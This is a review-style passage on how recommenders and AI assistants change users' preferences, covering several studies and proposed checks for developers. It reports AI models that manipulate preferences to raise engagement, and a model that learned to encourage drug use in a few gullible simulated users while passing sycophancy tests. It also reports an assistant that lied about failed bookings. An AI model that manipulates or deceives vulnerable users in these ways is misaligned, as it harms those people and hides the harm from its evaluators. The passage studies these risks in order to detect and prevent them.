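A developer can try to predict how a new system would change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this from logs. The developer trains a model on what a recommender showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates each person's preferences at the next step, and an assumed rule, similar to the Boltzmann formula, turns those preferences into a predicted choice. The developer can then simulate, one step at a time, how users would react to a new recommender and how their preferences would change.

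To tell whether a shift is a problem, the developer needs a baseline. The paper uses two: people's initial preferences and their "natural" shifts, the changes that would occur if a recommender showed items at random. It scores the items people choose under the new recommender by their preferences at that moment and by each baseline. A recommender that scores well only by the preferences it has induced deserves suspicion.

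The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes the sum of all three scores over time | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Someone who measured only engagement would choose the second recommender, which drove users' preferences toward one spot where their choices were easy to predict. The third got somewhat less engagement but kept users much closer to both baselines.

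These recommenders had trained directly on the simulated users. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained them on a user model learned from logs. The method still ranked the cautious recommender above the one that maximized long-term engagement, but it estimated the engagement maximizer's total score at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The method could make a manipulative system look less harmful than it is.

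The researchers had also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. With real users, the assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices could be wrong, which would cause the problems described earlier for inverse reinforcement learning. A random feed also influences users, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an assistant, since people asking about a quarrel don't want random replies. The method is most useful as a warning that helps developers choose which systems to examine before release.

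### Models that singled out susceptible users

An average shift can hide a large effect on a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model over several rounds of simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2%, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

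With so few susceptible users, the model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data, which worked in some settings. In a booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of traveling.

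These experiments are now two years old and used simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers chose. They show that training on feedback can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens with real users. Since then, OpenAI's GPT-4o update and work by Nie and colleagues at Meta have raised similar concerns about feedback from real users.

In later simulations, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) varied how clearly messages showed, for example, that a user was looking for validation. It found that safety training could reduce or worsen harmful behavior, depending on how the researchers designed the environment. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with good safety training will withstand bad feedback.

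*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) left out susceptible users. Its simulated users praised real features of an answer, such as its clarity, and accepted refusals without complaint. A model that trained continuously on these reactions could still become progressively misaligned. Removing manipulative or gullible users from a log may therefore not prevent this when a model repeatedly learns from its own conversations.

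Each of these studies covers only part of the loop in which a chatbot changes people and then learns from their behavior. Shi, Kirk and their colleagues measured how chatbots change real people but didn't train a chatbot on the results. The simulations included training but no real people.

### Text that the assistant wrote

When a user sends a message that the assistant drafted, a developer may treat the text as the user's own words and train on it. But neither of them can compare it with the message the user would have sent without help, because the user never wrote one.

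The draft may also have changed what she wanted to say. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI evaluate and build on the ideas it offers instead of searching their memories for ideas. The paper cites earlier experiments in which biased writing assistants changed both the opinions people expressed and the attitudes they held afterward, often without their noticing. A developer who surveyed those writers would find that their opinions matched the text, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant had expressed views they already held.

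People's acceptance of AI output can be misleading evidence of their values even when they know its flaws. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI saw the people who had used it as more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even after the researchers made them aware of the problem. Reward models trained on the study's data reduced the distortions but also made people less likely to accept the text.

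The writers probably had good reasons for their choice, such as clearer prose. But a log would show that they accepted the text and omit their objections. Some users have also regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them, as described earlier. Before showing a draft, a developer could ask a random sample of users to write one sentence about what they want to say, then check whether the final message says it. This would annoy some users, and writing the sentence might influence what they accept.

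### Checks and their costs

Randomized exposure is the most direct check. The developer assigns some users to different kinds of reply, regardless of what the system predicts they will like, and later gives everyone the same choice. This keeps unpopular options in the log and shows whether exposure changed what people choose. The assignment has to last longer than one conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, a month of conversations had a detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship, but a single conversation had none a month later. The drawback is that some people spend weeks with replies the developer expects to be worse for them.

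A randomized experiment can also miss an effect on a small minority. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and an assistant changes the later choices of half of them. The overall difference between the groups is then one percentage point. If about half of people would otherwise choose each option, a developer needs roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the developer could identify the susceptible users in advance, a few dozen in each group would be enough. This is a reason to look separately at people who seem lonely, dependent or eager for approval, though doing so means collecting sensitive information about them.

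To detect slow changes over several releases, a developer can keep a random group of users on an older version. This delays improvements for that group, possibly including safety fixes, and the company has to maintain two systems. The comparison measures only what has changed since the older version, which also influenced people. And the groups can affect each other, as when a woman on the old version receives messages that her partner wrote with the new one.

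To see whether a change lasts, the developer should ask people what they want before they start using the assistant, again after a month of use, and once more after a break from it. Many will drop out, and those who remain may be the most attached to the assistant. The developer should also use the same wording every time, because wording can change the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how people were asked which of two paths they preferred, and their answers moved toward the model of choice that each question favored.

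People who have never used the assistant can show what users might want without it, but they may have avoided it because they already wanted something different. Kirk and colleagues had this problem when they compared people who used an AI for a month with people who used it once, because they hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. Paying a random group of users to stop for a month gives a fairer comparison. But it is expensive, and people who have quit may differ from how they would have been if they had never started.

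None of these checks detects people who are steering the system. To detect steering, the developer could tell a random half of users that their ratings won't affect future replies, and keep that promise. If the two halves rate the same kinds of reply differently, some of the ratings are attempts at steering. However, the developer can't train on the ratings from the users who were given the promise.

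### Which influences people accept

One objection is that nobody has preferences free of outside influence for a developer to recover. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that tools, media, other people and the framing of a question shape what people want. Some institutions do this on purpose, as when schools teach tolerance or health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI influences preferences rather than try to match existing preferences.

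They are right that influence is unavoidable, so no comparison group can show what people would want without it. But people accept some influences and object to others. Someone may be grateful to a teacher who changed her taste in books, and angry to learn that a friend was paid to recommend one. A developer can find out which influences people accept by telling them how the assistant affects its users. In the quarrel case, if the developer's own experiments have shown that people who get agreeing replies tend to come back for more of them and become less willing to apologize, it could explain this and ask people whether they want an assistant that has these effects.

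People who have already changed may accept an influence only because it worked on them. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he would be glad that the system showed them to him. The developer should therefore ask the same question of people who haven't yet used the assistant. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also show that people can accept a product while objecting to one of its effects, so the developer should ask about the product and its effects separately.

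If new and long-standing users both accept an influence after learning about it, the developer can reasonably treat the resulting behavior as evidence of what users value. If only the long-standing users accept it, the influence itself may have caused their approval, so that approval is a poor reason to train the next version to exert more of the same influence.
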